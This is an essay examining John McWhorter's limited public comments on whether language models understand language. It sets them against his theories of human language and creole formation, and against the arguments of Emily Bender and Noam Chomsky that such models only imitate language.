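# John McWhorter on whether language models understand language or imitate it

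## What McWhorter has said about language models

John McWhorter, an American linguist at Columbia University, has commented occasionally on ChatGPT and other large language models. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems understand language or only imitate it. McWhorter has said little about that question, and in his known remarks on AI he never says plainly whether a language model understands what it writes. He has talked instead about translation, his students' essays, and an article that somebody published under his name.

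McWhorter's academic specialty is creoles, full languages that he says grew out of makeshift contact languages with few words and little grammar. He has also written an opinion column for The New York Times and some 20 books, and he hosts the language podcast *Lexicon Valley*. His account of human language is far more developed than his comments on machines, so anyone placing him in the debate has to infer a good deal that he hasn't said.

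### Training, form and meaning

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into short pieces, mostly words and parts of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the penalty smaller, then repeats the process with more text an enormous number of times.

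The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What does ChatGPT mean for grammar, cyberbullying, and the future of language?* (2023) compared this kind of prediction to the autocomplete on a phone. The comparison is fair about the task but less fair about the scale, because GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind the first ChatGPT, had around 175 billion parameters. Training on prediction alone also produces a system that continues a text but does not yet answer questions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, therefore trained the model further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters to favour answers that score highly.

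The dispute about understanding is over what a system can learn from such training. Form is the observable side of language, the marks on the page or the sounds in the air. Meaning is what the form conveys, though writers in this debate define it in different ways. McWhorter gave an example that shows the difference in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, though he was complaining about Shakespeare in the theatre and drew no lesson for machines. To Shakespeare, he said, "generous" meant "noble". Modern playgoers recognise the word, supply the modern sense, and lose track of what is being said, because the meaning has changed over 400 years while the form has hardly changed. A language model's position looks a little like the playgoer's, but worse, because the ChatGPT of 2022 had only the forms to go on.

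Sceptics conclude that a language model's output has no meaning. *Semantic Ghosts in Syntax* (2023), a blog post on GPT, argues this from a simple example in which the system is asked for the opposite of "down" and produces "up". According to the post, every other exchange is the same operation with more powerful software and a bigger database filling in the blanks, and GPT "neither understands nor means anything with what it says". The argument is weak where it generalises from this easy blank to all the others. Filling the blank at the end of a long and unfamiliar argument may take something that filling in "up" does not, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether it does. The post borrows its picture of GPT as a parrot from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, whom New York Magazine's *You Are Not a Parrot* profiled as a leading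 critic of the idea that chatbots resemble people. McWhorter has not publicly addressed her argument.

### The December 2022 interview

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed McWhorter for an hour and released the conversation around Christmas 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch. They spent about eight minutes on AI and the future of language, including some time on whether settlers on Mars would develop their own languages.

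Wiblin began with a listener's question. Language models already get through more books than a person could read in many lifetimes, so how different might an efficient language for very capable AIs be, and how much efficiency would they lose by keeping it comprehensible to people? McWhorter said this went "a little bit beyond my pay grade" but speculated that, since no single language expresses every shade of meaning found across languages, one might construct a language that did. He mentioned the invented language Ithkuil as something similar. People could read such a language at their own pace, while an AI could handle the "super-packed information" far faster. His answer assumes that a machine could work with fine semantic distinctions, but this is at most a slight concession that models understand language, because he was improvising on a topic he had just disclaimed and "handle" need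 not mean "understand".

Wiblin then asked McWhorter to imagine people all over the world talking to each other through translation models. He asked whether those models would have their own concepts, which would correspond only roughly to human ones and match no word in any human language. In that case, the English going in and the Chinese coming out would be "skins" over an AI language inside the network.

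McWhorter first objected, asking whether the constant supply of new material from the real languages would stop any such inner language from crystallising. The corpus, or stored body of text, would keep getting bigger and "ever more sensitive in itself", and he could not see what would turn the layer in between into its own set of thoughts and nuances.

Wiblin tried again, saying that a single model that translates among 20 languages can't rely on the concepts of any one of them. It would have to break a Norwegian word into more basic parts, such as a concept plus a positive tone, and build the word in the other language from those parts. He said this inner language would be a language in a sense, with more words than any human one, though nobody could speak it.

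McWhorter answered that he was "just stuck with the idea that these things are based on translated sources". He said that the Norwegian word is one thing, the English word is another, and "you just keep on building this Google Translate kind of corpus". He then restated Wiblin's idea as he now understood it: an intermediary platform "far in the future" would have meanings that differ from those of any individual language, and would end up shaping how people communicate. He called this a fascinating notion that a good science fiction writer should take up, and said the platform might end up shaping history unless its thoughts and biases were fairly broad and uninteresting.

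The two men were partly discussing different things. Wiblin was asking what happens inside a network, while McWhorter kept describing its training data. His description fits the statistical translation systems of the 2000s quite well, since they stored phrases matched across translated documents, with figures for how often each pairing occurred. A neural network keeps no such list. Training on translated sentences adjusts its parameters, and a new sentence then passes through layers of numbers that belong to neither language. Researchers have investigated whether those numbers amount to shared concepts. McWhorter's point about crystallising doesn't settle the question, because a network could have an inner code even if new text kept changing it. English changes all the time too, and nobody concludes that its speakers have no settled concepts.

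In late 2022 McWhorter probably had no worked-out view of how these systems operate, as his remark about his pay grade also suggests. By "based on translated sources" he meant what he thought the systems were built from. He didn't claim, as the imitation view would, that a machine with only other people's translations to draw on understands nothing. He admitted to being stuck on the idea of translated sources, and became interested once he saw that Wiblin meant something else. He also put off to the far future a possibility that Wiblin had raised about a kind of model that already existed.

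### ChatGPT as a stand-in

The podcast had planned for McWhorter to talk to a chatbot, but last-minute technical problems prevented it. Instead, Wiblin told ChatGPT to answer as if it were a linguistics professor at Columbia and asked it some of the same questions. The show's producer read out the replies.

Asked whether people can communicate meaningful information more quickly in some languages than in others, McWhorter said no. From what he had heard, a language that packs its units of meaning closely together tends to be spoken a little more slowly, "so everything comes out at par". In a polysynthetic language, where one word can express a whole sentence, speakers stretch that word out. Spanish and English have fewer units of meaning in each word and can be spoken faster. He guessed that this is because the human brain can take in chunks of meaning only at a certain rate, whatever the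 language, but added that he had "never thought about it very hard".

ChatGPT's answer began "Yes, it's possible". It said that simpler grammar and a smaller vocabulary might make communication more efficient, that idioms might slow it down, and that fluent speakers might get their meaning across faster than others. Speakers' fluency has no bearing on whether languages differ. The other two factors sound reasonable, but the answer never mentions the trade-off between density and speed, which was McWhorter's whole point.

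McWhorter and ChatGPT also differed on whether learning another language makes you smarter. ChatGPT gave the popular view, citing studies in which bilingual people often have better executive function, the ability to plan and focus. McWhorter had once said much the same in a TED talk, but he told Wiblin that the research had not supported it. The two agreed on whether English could ever degrade. McWhorter said, "When language breaks, we fix it", and ChatGPT reached the same conclusion in three paragraphs.

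This comparison is not a good test of understanding, because people who understand a question can still answer it wrongly, and McWhorter was relying on hearsay and a guess. A correct answer from ChatGPT would not have proved understanding either, since a system with no grasp of the subject could reproduce an answer that enough people had written down. The comparison does show that ChatGPT could stay on topic in good English and still miss the consideration that a linguist thought of first. A better test would vary the questions in a controlled way, for example by changing the wording but not the meaning, to see whether the answers depend on the wording or the meaning.

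Something a bit like that happened by accident when McWhorter wanted to know what the first Technicolor film was. ChatGPT named *The Gulf Between*, from 1917. Wiblin then asked for the first feature-length film in three-colour Technicolor, and ChatGPT named *The Wonder Car*, a supposed 1924 comedy about a man who inherits a revolutionary automobile. Wiblin replied that McWhorter thought it was *Becky Sharp*. ChatGPT answered "You are correct!" and gave the right year, 1935, and the right director. When Wiblin asked which of the two it was, ChatGPT kept both by distinguishing Technicolor's "3-color process" from its "3-strip process", although it had earlier said that the three-colour process used three strips of film.

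This exchange is more informative than the answer about information speed, because the replies changed to fit each new prompt and then contradicted each other. A sceptic would say the system was producing whatever sounded right next. But people caught in a mistake also invent distinctions, and a system could know what "first" and "film" mean without knowing the fact. It was also only one conversation, with a model from 2022 that newer ones have long since replaced.

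### Columns, broadcasts and a forgery

McWhorter's most substantial piece on language technology is a New York Times column of 25 July 2023 on whether translation apps will make learning foreign languages obsolete. According to MultiLingual's *How AI is changing the way we study languages*, he answered that they won't, but that technology is removing "most of the need to learn foreign languages for more utilitarian purposes", such as booking a hotel room. In the column he also describes his first encounter with ChatGPT, before Christmas 2022, when someone had it write an editorial in his style and then translate it into Russian. He found the editorial "intriguing enough", and a source he trusted told him the Russian was serviceable, if "hardly artful".

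In the same column, McWhorter wrote that a program cannot render casual conversation in a way that would "convey full humanity". His example was the sentence "Tomorrow I start my diet." Leaving out "will" or "am going to" adds a touch of drama, hinting that the speaker has put the diet off for a while and is now bracing to begin. A typical translation would be "Tomorrow I am going to start my diet", which keeps the basic fact but loses the tone.

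This is the nearest he comes to saying that machines miss part of what language conveys. But his claim is about the output, and a translation can be flat even when the translator understands the original, as happens with many human translators who know exactly what a sentence means but can't convey its tone. He also hedged the claim with "for now, at least". If a later program got the diet sentence right, McWhorter would have to give up the example, and he doesn't say in the column whether he would then think the program understood the sentence.

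His other appearances add little. He was the guest on *Episode 4* of the podcast *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* (2023), whose published description lists the irregularity of English, the ideal language and the equality of dialects as topics but does not mention AI. He is also a regular guest on the podcast *The Glenn Show*, but no statement he made there about machine understanding has been found. He speaks in public often, so he may well have made a passing remark on the subject somewhere.

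McWhorter's Atlantic essay "My Students Use AI. So What?", from the autumn of 2025, is about reading and schooling rather than whether language models understand language. A blog reposted its opening on 24 October under the heading *If Only I Could Find Solace Here* (2025). His students at Columbia rely on AI to read for them and to write their essays, and he asks who can blame them, since they will probably let AI do that work in their jobs anyway. He still wants them to learn to write an essay, with handwritten exams and class participation to make sure they do. In *Of AI and Our Desire to Believe the Kids are Alright*, a reply published by Education Next, Hess called the essay "glibly unserious" and argued that students learn to think by reading and writing without such help. Hess quotes a colleague, Robert Pondiscio, who complains that AI can perform education's outputs without any of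 its inputs. Pondiscio is worried about what students fail to learn, although his complaint resembles the argument that models only imitate language. McWhorter and Hess's disagreement about schoolwork doesn't depend on whether the software understands what it reads.

In the *Lexicon Valley* episode of 6 January 2026, McWhorter disowned a Ukrainian article that had his name on it. He judged that an AI had written it, called it "almost convincing", and said that it hovered around themes of his academic work. This was the second time he had seen a machine's attempt to imitate him, and this one had fooled someone or was meant to. A sceptic about machine understanding might take "hovered" to mean that the AI had picked up his topics without grasping what he thinks about them. But a human writer with a list of his book titles could have produced a similar article, and McWhorter was judging whether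 the article could pass for his.

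## How McWhorter explains human language, and what that implies for machines

McWhorter developed his ideas to explain human language, and he hasn't applied them to language models. Several are still relevant to whether a machine could understand language, especially his view that thought came before language.

### Thought before language

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked whether people reason in words or in underlying concepts that they later put into words. McWhorter said thought came before language "to an extent". Language would have evolved because it communicates thoughts more efficiently than snarls, postures and bites, and early humans who wanted to scavenge a dead elephant together already had something to communicate. He thinks a bonobo has thoughts too, and that the open question is whether it can express them.

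Wiblin suggested some evidence from homophones, words that sound alike but differ in meaning. People often have an idea and can't find the word for it, but they seldom mix up two ideas because the words sound the same. McWhorter agreed that our thoughts keep us from confusing words that happen to sound alike, and said that a lot of low-level jokes depend on pretending to confuse them.

McWhorter also doubted that any linguist believes we think in words rather than concepts. He was probably too confident, since he went on to mention people who have proposed that language emerged for talking to oneself, and Chomsky holds a similar view. McWhorter answered that language emerged for conversation and that silent self-talk came later. Even if he is wrong about that, the people who first talked to themselves presumably had thoughts to put into words, so he could still be right that thought came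 before language.

On McWhorter's account, some thought comes before language, but having language changes the quality of people's thought, and some thought can't happen without it. His example was respect. An animal can learn to leave a dangerous rival alone, but a child has to be told that Grandma is important because of what she knows and because she once saved the family. Language also lets people hand down an "encyclopaedia of knowledge", even without writing.

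### A modest inborn capacity

McWhorter thinks genes must specify something about language, since humans have it. His example is the ability to process speech in chunks of meaning, including whole words like "walk" and smaller units like the ending "-ed". He supposes this ability may have begun with the ability to hear sounds and music. He expects the inborn specifications to be broad and "maybe less dramatic" than followers of Chomsky propose, and he distances himself from their "bizarrely complex tree structures".

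He had made the same complaint at greater length in a 2016 Vox review of Tom Wolfe's book attacking Chomsky. He wrote that nobody had produced independent evidence for the elaborate machinery of Chomskyan syntax, and that the idea that sentences must have such a rich structure was "an assumption, not a finding". The linguistics blog Faculty of Language (2016) published an angry reply. McWhorter had described universal grammar as a sentence blueprint in the brain, but the reply described it as a recipe that children use to construct a grammar from what they hear. On this view, grammars can differ a great deal. The reply also said that linguists love to find empirical consequences of their formal machinery, but it gave no examples, and McWhorter had given almost none to support his charge.

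The recipe version is closer to McWhorter's own position than the blueprint he was criticising. Whether the inborn part is specific to language is still disputed, since an ability to chunk sounds might also serve music. A description of his lecture course, reposted in *Lecture 2* (Aldrich, 2018), presents this as an open question, with many linguists and psychologists treating language as one facet of general cognition. McWhorter did not simply side with Chomsky's opponents, and he found a rebuttal of one of them, the linguist Daniel Everett, "largely convincing". Everett had claimed that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, can't nest one idea inside another.

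If learning grammar took detailed inborn principles, a neural network without them would be at a serious disadvantage. McWhorter's more modest account of what is inborn makes this obstacle smaller but doesn't remove it, because he mentions chunking as only one part of the human endowment and doesn't list the rest. A system could also learn grammar without understanding anything.

### Constructions

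McWhorter thinks much of a language's expressive power comes from its constructions, which are sentence patterns whose meaning the words alone don't supply. A learner couldn't tell from the separate words of "The longer, the better" that one thing increases along with another. English speakers know the frame, which he rendered as "The uh-huh, the uh-huh", and fill in the gaps. "What are you doing here?" is even odder, because people ask it when they can see what the other person is doing, and they mean "Why are you here?"

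All languages have a massive collection of such patterns, he said, but they differ greatly in how many verb endings, genders and irregular forms they have. He regards most of these features as clutter, like the cans dragging behind a car after a wedding, because a language can do without them and lose no nuance.

People learn constructions through exposure, so a system that learns from text might learn them too. Text contains many variants of "The longer, the better", along with sentences that show what they mean. "What are you doing here?" seems harder to learn this way, because its meaning depends on what the speaker can see. Text still provides clues, since novels often describe the scene and a reply like "I came to see my brother" shows that the question was about a reason. But the model has to rely on a description of the scene that a person would see directly.

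On McWhorter's account, much of grammar, including verb endings, contributes nothing to communication. A foreigner who gets every ending wrong may still understand a conversation completely. Chatbots are impressive partly because their grammar is fluent and correct, but a model's mastery of irregular verbs is weak evidence that it understands language.

### How a pidgin becomes a creole

McWhorter's work on creoles is about people who have more to say than they have words for. A creole can begin when people with different native languages have to live together and the only language they share is one they all know badly. At first they have a pidgin, which consists of a few hundred words and some fragments of grammar. They stretch the words to new uses and bring in bits of grammar from their own languages until they have a full language with tens of thousands of words.

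This happened mostly under terrible conditions, such as plantation slavery. In Conversations with Tyler's *John McWhorter on Linguistics, Music, and Race* (2020), McWhorter described the origins of Saramaccan, a creole of Suriname that he has studied closely. In the 1660s, English colonists brought in Africans who spoke mainly Fongbe and Kikongo. The Dutch then took over the colony, and Portuguese-Jewish slave owners arrived from Brazil. Some of the enslaved people escaped into the rainforest, where their descendants speak a language that mixes all these sources and has features of its own.

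A new creole drops grammatical gender and long lists of verb endings. It also drops opaque words like "understand", whose meaning has nothing to do with standing under anything. It can still distinguish "I was going" from "I went", usually with one separate word for each tense.

McWhorter gives adults a much larger part in creating creoles than linguists once did. The older view was that adults made the pidgin and children turned it into a creole. Derek Bickerton gave the most ambitious version of this view in *Roots of Language* (2016, first published in 1981). He held that children create a creole in a single generation from an almost structureless pidgin, by means of a universal grammar that adults can no longer use. McWhorter told Wiblin that in Australia and Oceania, teenagers and adults gradually expanded pidgins until they could have real conversations, and the children who came later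 made the result "a real, real language". He also points out in *The Creole Debate* that later research undermined Bickerton's main example. The children who created Hawaiian Creole had plenty of exposure to full languages, since they went to school in English every day and spoke their parents' languages at home.

Other linguists deny that creoles begin as pidgins. Michel DeGraff argues that creoles come from adults learning a second language with only moderate disruption, much as Old English became Modern English. Salikoko Mufwene says that speakers select features from a pool that all the languages in contact supply. Enoch Aboh and Umberto Ansaldo take similar positions. *A Null Theory of Creole Formation*, which sets out this approach, argues that people build creoles through the same interplay of first- and second-language learning that produces other new languages.

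McWhorter replies with a sentence from Sranan, another creole of Suriname: "A hondiman no ben e bai wan oso gi mi" ("The hunter was not buying a house for me"). The past-tense marker *ben* comes from "been" and has replaced the ending "-ed", while *wan*, meaning "a", comes from the word for "one". This is hard for DeGraff's theory to explain, because "-ed" and "a" are common and not especially hard to learn. It is also hard for Mufwene's theory to explain, because Fongbe has no overt past marker and Sranan didn't take its articles from Fongbe. McWhorter concludes that Sranan's creators started from a drastically reduced English and expanded it.

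The largest piece of evidence against McWhorter is a 2017 study in which Damián Blasi, Susanne Michaelis and Martin Haspelmath compared 48 creoles with 111 other languages. Language Log's *No creoles?* reported that they found a statistical creole profile but attributed it to the large number of Western European and West African languages among the creoles' ancestors. Haspelmath said there is "no evidence for a pidgin stage" in these languages' history (*Humans Learn Complex Grammatical Patterns Even in Extremely Challenging Circumstances*, Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History). In *Against Uniformitarianism*, the sociolinguist Britta Schneider found McWhorter's use of Sranan against DeGraff convincing. But she noted that the earlier pidgin remains hypothetical, and that readers who don't know many creoles can't tell whether he has cherry-picked his sentences.

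The Sranan words are good evidence that people rebuilt parts of a grammar, but weaker evidence that a whole community once got by on a few hundred words. If McWhorter's opponents are right, the people who created creoles had much more language to work from, and he loses his best example of people making a language almost from scratch. Sign languages, which he says form in the same way, may be another example.

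McWhorter told 80,000 Hours that a human urge drives the process. Nobody is content for long with sentences like "Me sit under tree", he said, so people create something better. A language model's training is nearly the opposite, since the model receives enormous quantities of text in finished languages and has no need to tell anybody anything. The urge to communicate explains why people build languages, but understanding a language may not require it. A scholar, for example, can understand a Sumerian tablet without having anything to say to a Sumerian. The model's lack of this urge therefore may not mean that it lacks whatever makes language meaningful to people.

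### Age and language learning

McWhorter says that the ability to learn languages starts to "ossify" at about 13. After 13 or 14, he thinks, almost nobody but an obsessive can really learn a very complex one. He also uses this to explain why some languages are simpler than others. Viking settlers learned Old English badly as adults and married English-speaking women, and their children grew up hearing the broken version, so English lost many of its complexities. Few adults have ever had a reason to learn Estonian, so it has kept its 14 or more noun cases.

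These are facts about human brains, and a model has no childhood. The comparison with adults is still useful, because McWhorter thinks adults well past the best age for learning helped expand the pidgins. They could express complicated thoughts in the new language without having mastered the old one's grammar. A model might conceivably master a language's grammar without being able to express complicated thoughts.

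### *The Language Hoax*

In *The Language Hoax*, McWhorter attacks the popular belief that each language gives its speakers a different picture of the world. Linguists call this the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, or Whorfianism. He accepts that experiments have found "modest effects" of language on thought, but denies that they amount to a different way of seeing the world.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis described the main experiments in his review of the book, *Does the World Look Different in Different Languages?* (2016). Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Experimenters showed people one blue square above two others and asked which of the lower squares matched it. Russian speakers answered 124 milliseconds faster on average when the non-matching square fell on the other side of their light-dark boundary, and English speakers showed no such effect. The advantage vanished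 when the Russian speakers had to recite numbers at the same time, so it seemed to come from language. McWhorter calls the experiment "top-class" but considers an eighth of a second a poor basis for saying that speakers of different languages live in different worlds.

Other cases are harder to interpret. Speakers of Tzeltal, in Mexico, describe positions by absolute directions like north and south. When they turn around to copy an arrangement of objects on another table, they keep the compass directions, whereas English speakers keep left and right. McWhorter answers that the neighbouring Tzotzil do the same, although their language has words for left and right, so the environment must be responsible. Guy Deutscher, a linguist who expects language to have deeper effects, cites a pair of African peoples as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Davis notes that neither author mentions the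 other's example. He thinks that the experiments establish minor effects and that nobody yet knows whether larger ones exist. The argument has also spread to social science, where *Language, Thought, and Reality* (Pepinsky, 2022) criticised recent claims that language systematically affects people's values and behaviour.

In *The Language Hoax*, McWhorter argues that differences in grammar and vocabulary between languages hardly shape how people see the world. He isn't denying that people learn about the world from what others tell them, so the book doesn't show that a system with only language has no view of the world. A Russian learns very little from having two words for blue but could learn a great deal from a shelf of Russian books, and a model's training text is full of books. For the same reason, the book doesn't conflict with what he says about respect, which a child can learn about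 in any language.

### From prior thought to imitation

His view of how language began gives the imitation side a better argument. He sees language as a tool for expressing thoughts that people already had. A model that learns only from text starts with random parameters and no thoughts, so it has nothing to express and merely imitates the sentences of people who did.

McWhorter has endorsed only the opening claim, and he meant it to be about human evolution. He hasn't said that a trained model has no thoughts, or that a learner must have thoughts before it has language.

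The argument needs that last requirement, but the history of our species doesn't establish it. A learner doesn't have to acquire two abilities in the order that humans first did. Writing began long after speech, largely as a way of recording it, yet people who have been deaf from birth can learn to read and write without ever having heard a word. The bonobo is an example of thought without language, so it doesn't support the argument either. The sceptic needs an example of fluent language without thought, and using the model itself as that example would assume the conclusion.

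But McWhorter also grants that language carries an encyclopaedia of knowledge and can give a child the idea of respect. If so, some thoughts arrive through words, and a network that adjusts itself to billions of sentences may acquire some of them too. Training would then give it something to express, which it lacked at the start.

A sceptic can reasonably reply that the child who learns to respect Grandma has already met her, and has been afraid of people and fond of them. The words build on those experiences, and a model trained only on text has none. The main disagreement is whether text can make up for that. McWhorter hasn't said how much a learner must already be able to think before language can add to that ability.

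Telling homophones apart doesn't prove that a model understands language. Current models seldom confuse a river bank with a bank that lends money. McWhorter would take that as a sign of thought behind the words if a person did it, but a model might separate the two senses using only the neighbouring words.

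## Why Bender and Chomsky deny that models understand

Emily Bender and Noam Chomsky are probably the best-known linguists who deny that language models understand language. Bender argues that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone. Chomsky argues that language models learn in a way no child does and explain nothing about language.

### Bender and Koller's definitions

Bender made her argument with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, when the leading models were forerunners of ChatGPT such as BERT and GPT-2. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) take meaning to be the relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across by using the form. They write the relation as M ⊆ E × I. M is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is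 an intent that people can use *e* to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*.

The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window, which isn't part of language. Intents can also concern things outside language that aren't physical objects, such as bank accounts or imaginary worlds.

An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent, and the listener works back to the intent using the situation and what they know about the speaker. One of the paper's examples, from the psychologist Herbert Clark, is a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera". "Napoleon" conventionally names an emperor, and the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat.

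Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn intents or conventional meanings, because its data contains forms without the intents or meanings that go with them. Bender told TIME that anyone who thinks a system can learn what isn't in its training data is "expecting magic".

This step needs some care, because people often learn about things they can't reach. Astronomers worked out what the Sun is made of by studying its light, but they had many of the same elements on Earth and could see what light each one gave off when heated. On Bender and Koller's account, a system with only text has no such sample, not even one word it can compare with the thing the word stands for.

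Bender and Koller reject the objection that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same thing they were, but not from someone behind a screen. Babies learning English came to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after hearing Mandarin on television or radio.

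The Mandarin result doesn't fit the argument well. Telling speech sounds apart is a matter of form, so the babies needed a person even to learn form. Language models clearly learn form without one, so what babies need may be a poor guide to what a machine needs.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is very good at spotting statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Eventually O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

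O goes undetected while A is chatting about her day, since almost any coherent reply will do. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, though only because she reads a meaning into the reply.

Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O doesn't know what she means and can't help. To pass the Turing test, a machine must pass for a person in written conversation. O would fail it at this point "if A hadn't been eaten by the bear before noticing the deception". Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!"

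The story combines a claim about what O knows with a prediction that a learner with only form will eventually expose its lack of understanding, however much text it has seen. The reasoning is that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. The prediction has held up poorly, since current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. O wouldn't need to memorise every reply either, because a system that learns general patterns can reply to a message it has never seen. The claim about what O knows could still be true. If O had sent A a good design for a spear, Bender and Koller could still say that O had no idea what a spear was, but they would need an argument that didn't rely on O failing to help A with the bear.

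Bender and Koller's conclusion also applies only to systems trained solely to predict text, which is what they mean by a language model, so it covers less than people often suppose. They accept that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs. They say, for example, that a model trained only on Java programs couldn't learn to run one. Colleagues pointed out that public Java code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, but said that it would then have partial grounding, a connection to something outside the text.

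ChatGPT was trained to predict collected text, but it was also trained on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers. Many current models also take in images. The 2020 argument doesn't strictly apply to such systems, so Bender needs further reasons to say that they don't understand either.

### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, took it as established that language models have no access to meaning, and asked why people think otherwise. They argued that readers automatically form a picture of whoever wrote the words, including what that person believes and wants, even when nobody wrote them. The text then seems coherent, although the model has only stitched together linguistic forms from its training data by probability, "without any reference to meaning". They therefore called the model a "stochastic parrot",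 where "stochastic" means random or involving probability. Much of the paper is about other problems, such as the prejudices that models absorb from their training data.

One of their examples is a machine translation error. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and the software translated it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested him. The case is good evidence that people will read an intention into fluent text that its author never had. It is much weaker evidence about what the software understands, since a human interpreter can also make a terrible mistake.

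The paper also rejects test scores as proof of understanding. BERT had done very well on an English test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers then added altered copies of the questions, each with one piece negated, so that particular words no longer revealed the answers. BERT's performance fell to chance, which shows that its original score didn't measure understanding. Bender, Gebru and colleagues conclude that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do such tasks, but BERT's failure can't establish that about a later model that passes the altered test.

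Four days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", New York Magazine reported. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender answers this kind of remark by saying that people do reuse phrases they have heard, but because the phrases are "meaningful to us" and because they want to communicate something. A language model, she says, has no access to communicative intent. It has access only to "a shadow" of conventional meaning, since words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts.

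### Bender's view in 2026

If anything, Bender's position has hardened. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She classes large language models with image and video generators as machines for producing "synthetic media", and says that claims that anyone has achieved general "natural language understanding" are unsupported. She also says that the systems people call AI are all separate and built for particular purposes. That is true of the software that predicts protein shapes, but she lists translation and question answering as functions of different systems, and a single language model now does both.

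She has also become more suspicious of tests. In 2020 she and Koller thought SuperGLUE, a collection of varied language tasks, looked like "a good step", because a system that captures meaning should do well on many tasks. In 2026 she cites SuperGLUE as a case where people promoted a variety of tasks as a stand-in for generality. She hasn't contradicted herself, because a test can be useful even when people claim too much for it.

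Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to saying that somebody "asked" a chatbot a question or that it "told" them something, because these words imply an ability and a wish to communicate. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who argued in 1976 that a programmer who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. McDermott advised the programmer to name it "G0034" instead and see whether he can convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding.

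McDermott's advice leaves open the possibility that G0034 does so. Bender and Inie seem less willing to be convinced by results, since they write that even "the most flawless execution" of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. Their claim is about intelligence, but if it also holds for understanding, the octopus's failure with the bear wasn't essential to the argument.

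### Chomsky on children and grammar

*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), an essay in The New York Times, contrasts ChatGPT, a "lumbering statistical engine" trained on hundreds of terabytes of data, with a child who builds a grammar unconsciously, quickly and from "minuscule data". The essay hardly discusses meaning in Bender's sense.

Linguists call the argument behind this contrast the poverty of the stimulus. A child hears a limited number of sentences, and many sets of rules would fit them. Yet children settle on much the same rules as the people around them, and can apply those rules to sentences they have never heard. Chomsky infers that something inborn, called universal grammar, steers them away from the wrong rules. The essay compares it to a computer's operating system.

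The essay's example is "John is too stubborn to talk to". In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would be doing the talking, but without "Bill", John is the person nobody can reason with. A learner who relied on analogy might get this wrong. "John ate an apple" can be shortened to "John ate", which means he ate something or other. By the same pattern, "John is too stubborn to talk to" would mean John won't talk to somebody or other, but no English speaker takes it that way.

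Chomsky and colleagues say that a program "may well" make this mistake. They don't report trying the sentence on ChatGPT, although they print a long exchange with it about whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. They also blame the expected mistake on the program's inability to explain the rules of English syntax. Most English speakers can't explain those rules either, yet they understand the sentence. The argument depends on the child having the rules in its head, whether or not it can state them, and a network might also have the rules without being able to state them.

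It is also uncertain how much Chomsky now thinks is inborn. In the blog post *The Forever War*, Liberman (2022), a linguist who first heard Chomsky lecture in 1965, says that Chomsky's deepest commitment is to rationalism. On this view, the central features of language don't have to be learned because they follow from the logic of the situation, perhaps with the help of one small mutation. The mutation would have given people "merge", the ability to combine simple units into larger ones, so that "the" and "dog" make "the dog", which can then go into "chased the dog". With merge alone, a child wouldn't obviously know how to interpret "too stubborn to talk to", since a learner could build larger units under either interpretation.

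The argument from limited data is in dispute. In the comments under Liberman's post, one reader said that a program had refuted it by learning a wide range of artificial grammars from examples. Another replied that such grammars are too unlike natural ones for the result to matter much. The second reader has a point about the study's limits, but defending the argument would require evidence from natural languages.

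### Impossible languages and explanation

The essay next objects that language models learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". An impossible language is an invented one with rules that no human language is thought to use, such as saying every sentence backwards. If universal grammar limits which languages people can learn, a system without those limits is a poor model of a human learner. Linguists would learn little from its success with English about why English has the kind of grammar it does.

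The essay cites no experiment for the claim, and researchers have since tested it. But even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that a model fails to understand English. A person who could learn backwards English as easily as the ordinary kind would be very unusual, but might still understand ordinary English perfectly well.

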